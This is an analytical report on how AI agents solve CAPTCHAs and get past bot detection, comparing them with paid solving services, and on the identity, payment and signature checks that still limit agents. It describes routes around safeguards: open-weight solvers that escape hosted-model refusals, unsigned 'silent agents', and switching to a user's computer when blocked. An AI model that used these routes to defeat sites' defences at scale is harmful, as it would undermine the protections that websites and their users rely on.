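Software could solve many CAPTCHAs before general vision models existed. Ousat and colleagues cite research programs that solved distorted text more than 94% of the time. For image selection, *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) cites success rates of about 71% on reCAPTCHA v2 in 2016 and 83% in 2020.

In 2024, the program in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* reached a 100% success rate. Some of its answers may still have been wrong, because a visitor may have to solve several challenges in a row to pass reCAPTCHA v2. The study found no significant difference between the number of challenges the program and people needed. It also found evidence that reCAPTCHA v2 relies heavily on cookies and browser history.

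The 2024 program could recognize only 13 kinds of object. Salman and Bicakci later came across reCAPTCHA images of boats, taxis and tractors, which it didn't cover. The main advantage of a general vision model over the older programs is that it can attempt a wider range of challenges, including new kinds of object or puzzle, without more training.

### How well general models do

In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (2025), Teoh, Lin and colleagues tested Halligan, a solver built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on their benchmark of 2,600 challenges of 26 types. Halligan solved 1,577 of them (60.7%) without training on any of the types. According to Salman and Bicakci, its success rate fell by 15 to 50 percentage points when the challenges contained distractions such as image noise or advertising banners.

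*MCA-Bench* (2025) trained a separate version of one vision model for each kind of CAPTCHA. This can show how vulnerable a design is to a determined attacker, but not how an agent would handle a puzzle it had never seen.

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested general agents on 20 types of interactive puzzle. People solved 93.3%. The best agent, Browser Use with OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, and the same agent with GPT-4o solved 5.7%. Each agent went through the 20 types once, so 40% probably means 8 puzzles out of 20, which would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 64%.

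Those scores are now out of date. Less than a year later, some of the same researchers retested some of the puzzles with newer models. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 100% of the animal-selection puzzles and 80–90% of the Bingo puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two squares to complete a row.

Benchmark scores also depend on the software around the model. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its solver with a commercial browser agent on Open CaptchaWorld, using the same three models in both. The solver's success rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher than the commercial agent's.

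For the June 2026 benchmark, reported in *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) gave eight models ten types of puzzle, first on a clean page and then on a page with irrelevant or misleading content around the puzzle. They also made harder versions of five types. For eight types, they ran another test in which the page accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags also passed a check. The table shows the five models with the highest scores on clean pages.

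| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder versions (five types) | Answer only (eight types) | Answer and movement (eight types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 6.0% | 29.6% | 5.0% |

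All five models read distorted text almost perfectly. They had much more trouble clicking icons in the right order, and even Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5% of the time on a clean page. These tests date from the first half of 2026, and AI companies have released newer models since then.

### Seeing the answer and carrying it out

*COGNITION* (2025) examined which CAPTCHA designs still resist models when time, retries and money are limited. According to Ousat and colleagues, its tests of seven models on stored images found that broad recognition was largely solved, but accuracy stayed below 20% on six types of puzzle, including ones that required exact positions or counting in a cluttered scene. Models often described the right target but gave coordinates outside the accepted area.

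Song and colleagues' movement check exposed a different weakness. On a slider puzzle, it required a continuous drag without sudden jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 aligned the slider correctly 98% of the time, but its success rate was only 10% when the drag also had to pass. On a board puzzle, where the check was mainly that each move was legal, its score fell only from 63% to 60%.

Some of the failures may come from the harness rather than the model. The results are also fairly noisy. GPT-5.4 did better on one puzzle with the movement check than without it, even though an extra requirement can't make a puzzle easier.

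Song and colleagues report no human baseline, which is the more serious limitation. The check might reject many people too, so the low scores aren't enough to tell whether it separates agents from people. The researchers also wrote the rules themselves and didn't try to reproduce a commercial service's full detection system.

Speed can also matter. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed reCAPTCHA v2 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the challenges timed out. Roundtable sells a competing product, so it benefits from evidence that reCAPTCHA is weak.

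When an agent passes a CAPTCHA, that doesn't always show that its model can solve one. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern passed reCAPTCHA v2 and hCaptcha, but both companies document dedicated CAPTCHA-solving systems in their products. Manus and BrowserOS, an AI browser, often found and interacted with the challenge but couldn't complete it.

### Models compared with paid solving services

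Services that sell CAPTCHA answers now use human workers, software or both, and customers can't tell which produced an answer. Ousat and colleagues tested seven of these services. Some returned reCAPTCHA v2 answers in 4 to 14 seconds, and the fastest of these were probably automated. Others took 40 seconds or more, which is consistent with a person or a real browser doing the work.

The table compares these services with two solvers built on general models, Oedipus and Halligan. Oedipus splits a reasoning puzzle into smaller steps. Its figures, and Halligan's cost and delay, come from Salman and Bicakci.

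| Solver | Challenge | Success | Typical delay | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven paid services | reCAPTCHA v2 | 100% | About 50 seconds | $0.10–5 |
| Two paid services | Hard hCaptcha puzzles | 58% and 100% | 103 and 83 seconds | $1.45–2.99 |
| Halligan | 26 types | 60.7% | 22 seconds | $24 |
| Oedipus | Reasoning puzzles | 63.5% | Over 100 seconds | $30–130 |

Halligan cost almost five times as much as the most expensive service, but the comparison is approximate because the services' prices cover every type of CAPTCHA they support and the solvers faced different challenges. If Halligan's $24 paid for 1,000 attempts, including failures, 1,000 correct answers would cost about $40. Halligan's figures are for GPT-4o, and a newer model could be cheaper or more accurate.

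The price difference matters more at scale. If an agent needs ten model calls to solve a puzzle and each call costs one cent, the puzzle costs 10 cents, compared with 0.3 cents from a service that charges $3 per 1,000 puzzles. Someone who sends an agent to open one account wouldn't notice the difference, but an operator who needs a million answers would pay $100,000 instead of $3,000.

### What changes when the solver needs no outside service

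An operator needs an account and a way to pay to use a solving service, but an agent that can solve the puzzle itself needs neither. This matters most for an agent working without a person's help, since each outside service is another place where it could fail or leave a record.

The agent still depends on whoever runs its model. A hosted model can refuse a task, as Claude for Chrome did with Prosopo's CAPTCHA. Perplexity's Comet refused to fill in Ousat and colleagues' login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. If the operator runs an open-weight model instead, the company that made it can't intervene.

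Open-weight models are already competitive with some older solvers. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) trained two Qwen3-VL models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Training raised their average success rates on Halligan's 26 CAPTCHA types by 14.5 and 11.4 percentage points, respectively, and both then slightly outperformed Halligan. The larger model wasn't consistently better, so useful performance on these puzzles may not require a very large model.

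Salman and Bicakci built a solver that works only from screenshots and uses no outside service. It combines an open-weight vision model with a smaller, specialized image detector, and was 85.4% accurate across 16 kinds of object. That figure measures object recognition, not the share of CAPTCHAs the solver would pass. If it classified each of nine images with 85.4% accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all nine right only 24% of the time. The pass rate could be higher, because mistaking a car for a bicycle doesn't matter when the task is to find buses.

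Established operators can already buy answers cheaply, so they gain less from a self-contained solver, except perhaps on less common puzzles. Only two of the seven services supported hCaptcha, and a service has little reason to support a CAPTCHA that few customers encounter. A general model can try such a CAPTCHA immediately, so small websites with unusual puzzles could lose some of the protection they had because they were unprofitable to target.

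### New puzzles and more scoring

One response is to design puzzles around what models do badly. Liu and colleagues created 27 types, with tasks such as following motion, judging shadows and assembling a jigsaw. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles and took 31 seconds on average. The best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. In one failed jigsaw attempt, an agent pressed the submit button without dragging a piece. Giving Gemini 3 Flash more time to reason raised its score only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

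GPT-5.2's attempts cost $3,122 in total. Its score on each type was a multiple of 20%, which suggests that it tried five puzzles per type, or 135 altogether. If so, it solved eight, at about $390 each. Services sell answers to other CAPTCHAs for less than a cent, so no bulk operator would pay that much.

However, the researchers kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. Similar models were therefore likely to score low, and their scores don't show how long the puzzles will resist newer models. Agents also had difficulty with Open CaptchaWorld's puzzles in 2025.

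A bot's low success rate also offers limited protection if the bot can keep trying. A bot with a 5.9% chance of passing on each independent attempt would pass at least once in ten attempts about 46% of the time. The site would need to limit retries, but a strict limit would also lock out some people who make mistakes.

Another response is to alter the images so that they confuse a solver but not a person. In Salman and Bicakci's tests, these changes reduced a specialized detector's accuracy from 83% to zero, but the general vision model still achieved 75%. They also simulated a year in which the website changed its alterations every month, and their combined solver recovered each time. No real CAPTCHA provider took part, so a provider with other defenses might do better.

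Websites can also rely more on scoring visitors, which solving services are much worse at getting past. The seven services' answers passed reCAPTCHA v3 23% of the time on average. Three services never passed, and the best passed 63% of the time. Ousat and colleagues suggest that an answer produced on the service's own computers carries little of the browser history that reCAPTCHA v3 evaluates. An agent working in an established browser profile may already have that history.

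Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five products that score visitors without showing a puzzle and found large differences in how well they detected agents, but Roundtable sells one of the five. Google has since moved reCAPTCHA into a broader fraud-prevention product that also covers accounts and transactions. In *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*, Google managers Zhen and Hamilton (2025) include identifying AI agents among the questions that businesses now face. Cryptographic and device-based proofs could help identify agents because they don't depend on a puzzle.

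### The burden on people

Every visible challenge takes up legitimate users' time. If a website showed Liu and colleagues' puzzles to 100,000 people a day, those people would together spend about 860 hours a day solving them, and around 1,200 would fail on the first attempt.

Solving time captures only part of the burden CAPTCHAs place on users. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,400 people solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs, found large differences between the main types, and people didn't always prefer the quickest ones. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed more than 3,600 users of reCAPTCHA v2 for 13 months. Solving times differed between users recovering a password and those creating an account, and education also affected performance. The researchers concluded that websites should stop using reCAPTCHA v2 and similar technology.

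Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people with disabilities may face a heavier burden. A blind visitor can't judge shadows in a picture, and someone with a tremor may struggle to drag a piece precisely. A movement check could also reject people who use a keyboard or assistive software instead of a mouse. Liu and colleagues recommend offering alternatives, but they didn't report results for disabled users separately in their human study.

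Audio alternatives can weaken visual CAPTCHAs. Ousat and colleagues cite research in which ordinary speech-recognition software passed reCAPTCHA's audio challenges. If a website makes its visual puzzles harder but keeps an easy audio version, bots can use the audio version instead. Removing it would exclude some blind visitors.

Scoring spares most people the puzzle, but it can disadvantage anyone whose browser has little history, such as a person who regularly deletes cookies or has just bought a computer. They may not know why the site rejected them, and the site may not offer a puzzle they can solve to get in.

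## When is a screen-control agent cheaper or more capable than a script?

Many websites never challenge a visitor, and some welcome automation. On those sites, a script is usually cheaper for a task repeated hundreds of times on a page that rarely changes. An agent is often cheaper for a task done only a few times or on a different website each time. It can also attempt some tasks that are hard to script.

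### What needs a model and what needs vision

A model can work out the steps from an instruction. If a user asks for the cheapest morning flight, the model can look for the search form on an airline's website, even if no developer has studied the site. It can also handle the renamed fields and cookie notices that stop a script.

A model that reads the DOM can also find a renamed field or close a notice without screenshots, because both appear in the DOM. It needs screenshots when the controls don't appear there. Some maps, games and design programs draw their interface on a canvas, a rectangle that the page's code fills with pixels. The DOM lists the canvas as one element and usually has no entries for the buttons drawn on it. A remote desktop in a browser tab has the same problem, because the page only displays a picture of another computer's screen. Zhou, Li and colleagues note in *OpenGCUA*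 (2026) that the screen is the one interface that always works, since every application has pixels.

| Situation | Script | Model reading the DOM | Model working from screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page that no one has prepared for | Needs a developer | Can attempt it | Can attempt it |
| Field renamed in the code | Stops | Can find the new name | Unaffected |
| Same code, new appearance | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Has to recognize the new design |
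| Buttons drawn on a canvas | Can click fixed positions or match stored images | Usually can't find them | Can attempt it |
| Whether a field holds the right text | Reads it directly | Reads it directly | Has to read it from the image |

Working from screenshots also adds a source of error, because the model has to put the pointer in the right place. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each type of action brought an agent closer to its goal. For Claude Opus 4.8, 92.5% of clicks did, but only 74.3% of drags and pointer movements. The open-weight model MiniMax M3 scored 39% on clicks and often missed basic targets such as a window's close button.

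Some information is in neither the DOM nor a screenshot. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) includes 79 tasks that depend on audio or video, such as finding what someone says in a podcast. Its harness gives agents separate tools for transcribing sound and extracting video frames.

### The cost of one success

A script costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to write and maintain it. An agent needs little preparation, but every attempt costs money and many attempts fail. The useful comparison is therefore the cost of each success:

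Script: (B + M + n × c_s) / (n × q_s)

Agent: c_a / q_a

B is the cost of building the script, M is the cost of repairing it, and n is the number of runs. Each run of the script costs c_s and succeeds with probability q_s. Each attempt by the agent costs c_a and succeeds with probability q_a.

Take an invented case in which building and repairing the script costs $300, each run costs $0.001, and 95% of runs succeed. The agent costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, so each success costs $0.50. The script becomes cheaper after this many runs:

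n = (B + M) / (q_s × c_a / q_a − c_s) = 300 / (0.95 × 0.50 − 0.001) ≈ 633

If a coding model writes the script and reduces the cost of building and repairing it to $10, the break-even point falls to about 21 runs.

| Runs | $300 script, per success | $10 script, per success | Agent, per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $31.58 | $1.05 | $0.50 |
| 100 | $3.16 | $0.11 | $0.50 |
| 633 | $0.50 | $0.02 | $0.50 |
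| 10,000 | $0.03 | $0.002 | $0.50 |

The number of websites matters as much as the number of runs. A company that checks prices 10 times on each of 500 suppliers' sites makes 5,000 runs, but it may need 500 scripts. At $10 each, the scripts would cost $5,000, while the agent could produce as many successful runs for less than $2,500.

One of the model's assumptions is that attempts are independent, so a task the agent has just failed still has a 60% chance of success on the next attempt. If the agent instead always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and always fails at the other 40%, retrying only wastes money.

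Another assumption is that failures are harmless and easy to notice. Suppose instead that each failure costs $5 to find and correct, perhaps because the agent ordered the wrong item. The cost per success for the agent becomes:

(c_a + (1 − q_a) × 5) / q_a = (0.30 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.6 ≈ $3.83

The script also fails sometimes, but much less often, so the $300 script now becomes cheaper after about 88 runs.

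The number of repairs also depends on how often the site changes, so M may keep growing even if the script seldom runs. If a script runs once a week and a monthly redesign costs $50 to fix, repairs alone add about $12 per run, and the agent would be cheaper no matter how long the job continued.

Actual prices vary widely. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), an agent compared products in a test shop and put the cheapest in its cart. The run took 3.4 minutes and cost about 15 cents. This was a single successful run, so it gives a value for c_a but not for q_a. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) cites community tests in which routine tasks cost $1.00 to $3.20.

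Chundru also estimates that an agent would cost $150 to extract data from 500 profiles, or $0.30 each, and that aggressive caching could reduce the total to $15. If the agent cost $0.03 per attempt, the $300 script in the invented case would break even after about 6,450 runs instead of 633, and the $10 script after about 215 instead of 21.

### Using the model to write the script

Instead of paying a developer or paying for a model at every step, an operator can pay for one model call that writes a reusable workflow. In Chundru's system, a program first removes irrelevant code from the page, then a model reads what remains and writes the complete workflow, including any loops through pages of results. Ordinary software can run that workflow repeatedly without calling the model again. Across five models, the call cost between $0.002 and $0.092.

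For data extraction, the model produced a usable workflow in 46 of 50 attempts, and 98% of those extracted the right fields, for a combined success rate of about 90%. For form filling, it produced a usable workflow in 8 of 10 attempts, and those were 95% accurate, for a combined rate of about 76%. Chundru, who works at Selfotix, says a person can correct most of the remaining errors. That person's time would probably cost far more than the model call, so $10 is a more realistic build cost than nine cents.

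If a page changes and the software can't find an element, the system is designed to stop and ask the model for a replacement. Chundru acknowledges that only long-term studies could show how rarely this would happen. *Good to Go* (2026) describes a similar approach, which records the tools an agent used on its first run, replaces details such as dates with variables, and replays the recording without the model.

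An agent can also serve as a backup for a script. With the invented numbers, a system that ran the script first and called the agent only after a failure would cost about 1.6 cents per task, plus the cost of building and repairing the script. It would succeed on 98% of tasks if it detected every script failure and the agent did as well on those tasks as on others.

### How often agents finish realistic tasks

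The invented case's 60% success rate is plausible for some tasks and far too high for others. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 long tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agents worked from screenshots and had up to 500 steps. The main score counts only fully completed tasks, while a second score gives partial credit for about 27 checkpoints per task.

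In June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit. The same model had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, which has much shorter tasks. Its failures rarely came from trouble operating the screen. More often, agents forgot a requirement, missed an email that arrived during the task, or guessed when they should have asked the user. In a comparison by task length, no model completed a task expected to take more than 163 minutes.

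Newer models do better. By October 2026, Zhou and colleagues had reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 36.6% of tasks using only the screen. They used a later version of the benchmark and left out the 26 tasks that need internet access, so this result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one.

*OSWorld 2.0* uses its own copies of websites, partly to avoid bot defenses and pages that change. Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live sites, with 300 tasks across 136 popular websites. According to *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), people needed 1 to 5 steps for 83 tasks, 6 to 10 for 143, and at least 11 for the other 74. An agent succeeds at a task only if it meets every condition, such as applying the correct price filter. An AI model judges this from screenshots and the agent's actions. *Avenir-Web* (2026) reports that the judge agrees with people 85.7% of the time on average.

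Scores on live websites are hard to compare. They can drift as sites change, so *RMSWeb* (2026) tested all its models within the same period. It also used a different AI judge from *Avenir-Web*. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports that one configuration of its agent completed 25.7% of all 300 tasks, without solving any CAPTCHAs. This result comes from one system and isn't an upper limit for current agents.

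The same configuration scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks of WebVoyager, another live test, and 69.2% after the researchers removed outdated tasks and tasks they considered impossible to complete from their network. The judge had counted 17 of the 107 removed tasks as successes, so either some of them were possible or the judge was too lenient.

A larger test gave similarly low results. *WebRetriever* has 1,550 tasks on 800 live websites (*WebFovea*, 2026). *WebRetriever* (2026) reports that agents averaged a 21.1% success rate on basic navigation when people assessed their work, though the best agent did better.

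In *Computer Agent Arena* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues asked people to write their own tasks, watch two anonymous agents attempt them on identical computers, and choose the better one. They kept 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. Users judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet correct 52.3% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 52.0%, and OpenAI's Operator 37.4%, though these models are now old. When both agents were correct, users didn't consistently prefer the faster one. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won most often.

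Two of the benchmarks also report costs, so it is possible to calculate a cost per success. *OSWorld-Pro* has 305 tasks averaging nine dependent subgoals each, and an AI judge checks whether the agent completed every feasible subgoal.

| Test | Model | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | $196 |
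| *OSWorld 2.0* | MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | $52 |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | $5.60 | $7.21 |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | $0.51 | $0.69 |
| *OSWorld-Pro* | Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | $0.20 | $0.36 |

MiniMax M3 has the lowest cost per success of the three models shown for *OSWorld 2.0*, at $52, but it completed only about five of the 108 tasks. If the other tasks are beyond its ability, cheap retries won't finish them. The $52 figure would then apply only to the tasks it can do, and someone with a harder task would need a more capable model.

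### How far behind are open-weight models?

An operator can run an open-weight model without paying its developer for each call, but these models usually complete fewer tasks than closed ones. The table compares them with the best closed model in the same test. *OpenComputer* (2026) is a set of computer tasks from May. *MyPCBench* (2026), from June, has 184 tasks on a simulated person's computer and gives agents a command line as well as the screen.

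| Open-weight model | Test | Success | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA-32B | *Computer Agent Arena* | 38.5% | 52.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | *Computer Agent Arena* | 15.9% | 52.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | *OpenComputer* | 58.8% | 68.3% |
| EvoCUA-8B | *OpenComputer* | 10.9% | 68.3% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | *OpenComputer* | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | *MyPCBench* | 7.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | *OSWorld-Pro* | 55.1% | 77.7% |

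ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 came closer in *Computer Agent Arena*, at 49.9%. But the paper groups it with proprietary agents, so the version tested may not be one that anyone can download.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how familiar the task is. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B had a reported score of 52.3% on OSWorld-Verified but scored 5.7% on *OpenComputer*. EvoCUA-8B had a reported 46.1% on the first and scored 10.9% on the second. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next completed 66.7% of tasks with less common programs but only 32.9% of tasks in less common versions of Linux. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.1% and 78.5% on the same two groups. Performance on unfamiliar tasks matters because the main reason to use an agent instead of a script is that it can handle interfaces no one has prepared for.

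Open-weight models are improving quickly, though. Qwen 3.6 27B completed 10.2% of the *OSWorld-Pro* tasks, and Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer model of the same size, completed 32.1%.

### Combining code with the screen

The short programs that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra can do more per model call than OpenAI's computer tool, which remains available. With the computer tool, the model can request several clicks and keystrokes at once, but it has to choose them all before it sees the result of the first. A program can check each result as it runs and adjust its next step. To enter 30 expenses, for example, a program can repeat the same steps for each row and stop if an error message appears, without calling the model 30 times.

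Zhou and colleagues recorded GPT-6 Astra working this way. Before sending an email, its program copied the draft from the mail application, compared it with a saved version, and clicked Send only if the two matched. In another task, a single program visited seven sections of a website and used the DOM to check that it had reached each one.

OpenAI advises developers to give the model a new screenshot whenever the screen's state is unknown and after each short group of actions. But the model may not need one after every step. When Zhou and colleagues made screenshots available on request to two models, both scored slightly higher than with an automatic screenshot after each program, although they also took more steps.

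The same researchers compared several setups on the 82 offline tasks from *OSWorld 2.0*. The table gives partial-credit scores.

| Model | Screen only | Screen and command line | Programs combining both | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.9 | 57.2 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28.0 | 50.9 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 29.6 | 55.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement came from adding the command line, which lets a model work directly with files and software on the computer. That advantage may not carry over to websites, because a visitor can't run commands on the site's server. Letting the model write programs added another 5 to 7 points, which is more relevant to websites because a program can operate a page through Playwright. Zhou and colleagues were testing their own system and reported selected runs, so an independent test might find smaller gains.

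GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest with the screen alone, also improved with the full system. It completed 46.3% of tasks instead of 36.6% and used about a third as many steps. The open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed Astra in partial credit by 26 points with the screen alone and by 16 with the full system. But its share of fully completed tasks rose only from 15.9% to 22.0%, so the gap on that measure grew slightly.

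*WebArena-Pro* also found that coding agents scored higher than general browser agents. The best two, Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3% of 300 tasks on copies of common web applications. The best general browser agents completed 30.3%. But the browser agents ran on different models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the difference came from writing code.

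Giving an agent more tools doesn't always help. CoAct-1, which can write code and call other software as well as control the screen, completed 60.1% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, but users of *Computer Agent Arena* judged it correct only 41.8% of the time. It did well on technical tasks but often chose the wrong tool for everyday ones. The Arena result comes from only 110 votes and an older model, but it shows that code can be a poor choice when clicking a button would be enough.

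Models now do a lot of programming even in tests of screen control. In *OSWorld 2.0*, every model received screenshots, but GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, file operations and other programmatic methods. Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those methods and the visible interface. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't measure only how well a model works from screenshots.

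How often a system calls the model is therefore a more useful question than whether it uses pixels or scripts. In Chundru's example of 500 profiles with five steps each, an agent that chooses every action needs 2,500 calls, while one that writes a program for each profile needs 500. If the agent saves the first program and reuses it, it needs one call, plus any calls for repairs. The saved program is an ordinary script, even if the model worked from screenshots to write it.

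## What still blocks an agent that can operate any page?

An agent that can use every button on a website can still get stuck, because some steps require things that aren't on the page. Suppose someone tells an agent to start selling used cameras on an online marketplace:

| Step | What the agent does on the page | What else the marketplace checks | What the check is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an account | Fills in a form and perhaps solves a CAPTCHA | Browser, network address and behavior | Mostly the interface |
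| Confirm a phone number | Types in a code | Whether the seller receives messages at that number | A phone line |
| Prove identity | Uploads a document and a selfie | Whether the document is real and the face matches | A person |
| Pay fees and receive money | Enters card and bank details | Whether the bank approves and the names match | Money and a person |
| Build a history | Lists cameras and answers buyers | Account age, completed sales and complaints | Time and conduct |
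| Survive later review | Answers any questions | Disputed payments and links to other accounts | Conduct, devices and money |

Screen control helps an agent act on the page, but passing phone, identity and bank checks depends mostly on who is behind the agent. A real seller can give the agent her own phone number, passport and bank account details, so the checks may take her only a few minutes. An operator who wants a thousand accounts, or wants to stay anonymous, has to get these things some other way. People using scripts could already buy accounts and phone confirmations, and using an agent doesn't lower the price.

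A phone check tests whether the visitor can read messages sent to a number, so an agent with access to its owner's messages can pass it without a person's help.

### Checks that don't depend on spotting automation

Identity verification usually starts with a photo of a passport or driver's license. Software looks for signs of forgery and compares the photo with a selfie. The visitor may also have to turn their head on camera to show that a live person is there. An agent can upload the files, but it has no face or legal identity of its own. A forged document or a person who sells the use of their identity might get past the check, but that success wouldn't come from the agent's skill at operating the upload page.

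Payment-fraud scoring estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent. A shop can consider whether the billing address matches the card, whether the order is unusually large, and how many cards the same device has tried. It should accept an order if the expected profit exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

Here p is the probability of fraud, G is the profit on a genuine order and L is the loss on a fraudulent one. If a genuine order earns $10 and a fraudulent one costs $90, the shop should accept orders with less than a 10% chance of fraud. Under this rule, the shop can reject a person with a stolen card and accept an agent that uses its owner's card and ships to its owner's home. Automation matters only if it changes the estimate of p, for example because orders from rented servers have often been fraudulent. In doubtful cases, the bank can ask the cardholder to approve the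 payment in its app.

Rate limits cap how much one account, card, device or network address can do in a given time. They apply to people too, though few people reach them. Together with later review, they determine what each action costs a bulk operator:

Cost per action = A / (r × d)

The cost per action is the price of an account divided by the number of actions it can take before the site closes it. If an account costs $0.50, can send 20 messages a day and lasts five days, each message costs half a cent. If the site closes the account after one day, each message costs 2.5 cents. In either case, sending 10,000 messages a day would take 500 accounts at a time. Someone whose agent sends only three messages would not reach the daily limit.

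A site can review accounts later, using evidence that didn't exist at sign-up. A cardholder may dispute a payment weeks afterward, or the site may notice that fifty sellers share one bank account. Twitter's mass suspension of bulk sellers' accounts also came after sign-up.

Device attestation tests whether a request comes from a genuine device. The site sends a random number, and a protected chip in the phone or computer signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. The site then checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. A simulated phone on a rented server has no such key. But the signature doesn't show who is using the device, so an agent running on a user's own phone could pass. A site can limit the number of accounts per device, which forces a bulk operator to buy more hardware. Phone apps can use attestation more easily than websites can. A site that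 required it from everyone would lock out people with older or unusual devices.

### What a signature proves

Web Bot Auth, the scheme that lets a bot sign its requests, came from Thibault Meunier, an engineer at Cloudflare, according to Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots*. The scheme is going through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It builds on an existing standard for signing web requests and works in three steps:

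1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one.
2. The agent's software signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the website's domain and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it on another site or much later.
3. The website, or the service protecting it, retrieves the public key and checks the signature.

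A valid signature shows that someone with the company's private key signed the request, but not that the customer wanted a particular purchase or that the agent understood the instructions.

Some newer schemes add that kind of information. Akamai, which sells bot defenses, describes one called Know Your Agent, in which an agent registers, passes an identity check and then sends an encrypted token with each request. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also gives the merchant information about the customer's identity and payment. These schemes need cooperation from agent companies, websites and payment companies, so Akamai expects adoption to take time.

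Fingerprint, which sells visitor identification, says it can recognize authorized agents with 100% certainty. Its scheme includes agents from OpenAI, Manus and the browser company Browserbase. The claim is plausible for an agent whose requests carry a valid signature, since forging one would require the private key. But it doesn't cover agents that don't sign their requests. People's browsers don't sign theirs either, so a site that rejected every unsigned visitor would reject almost all of its customers. Unsigned agents therefore face the same detection methods as before.

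Maynard, a security strategist at Akamai, calls these unsigned visitors "silent agents". They work through an ordinary browser or inside a customer's own logged-in session. His examples include Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, and Instinct, an assistant that operates a cloud desktop with its user's stored credentials. OpenAI's Dots signs its requests when it runs in the cloud but not when it uses the customer's own computer. If a website blocks the cloud browser, OpenAI advises customers to have Dots use their own computer instead.

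Maynard also warns websites against admitting an agent just because its headers and behavior match a known product. A reseller's bot could copy both and get the same exemption. Akamai would profit if websites bought more detection, but the risk is real wherever a site recognizes agents by patterns instead of cryptographic signatures.

### Policy, detection and accident

A website's owner may block an agent deliberately, or the site's defenses may block an agent the owner meant to allow. Even a deliberate block requires detecting the agent, unless the agent's operator cooperates.

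Amazon deliberately blocked Meta's Muse assistant. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on September 20 that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon then saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating the store's conditions of use. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

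If Muse didn't identify itself, Amazon must have recognized it some other way. Muse is a relatively easy target, because it runs in Meta's cloud and anyone at Amazon could sign up and study its visits. With a private agent on one person's laptop, Amazon would have far less to study and no large company to negotiate with or sue. The block on Muse is therefore weak evidence that Amazon would catch an agent that nobody had told it about.

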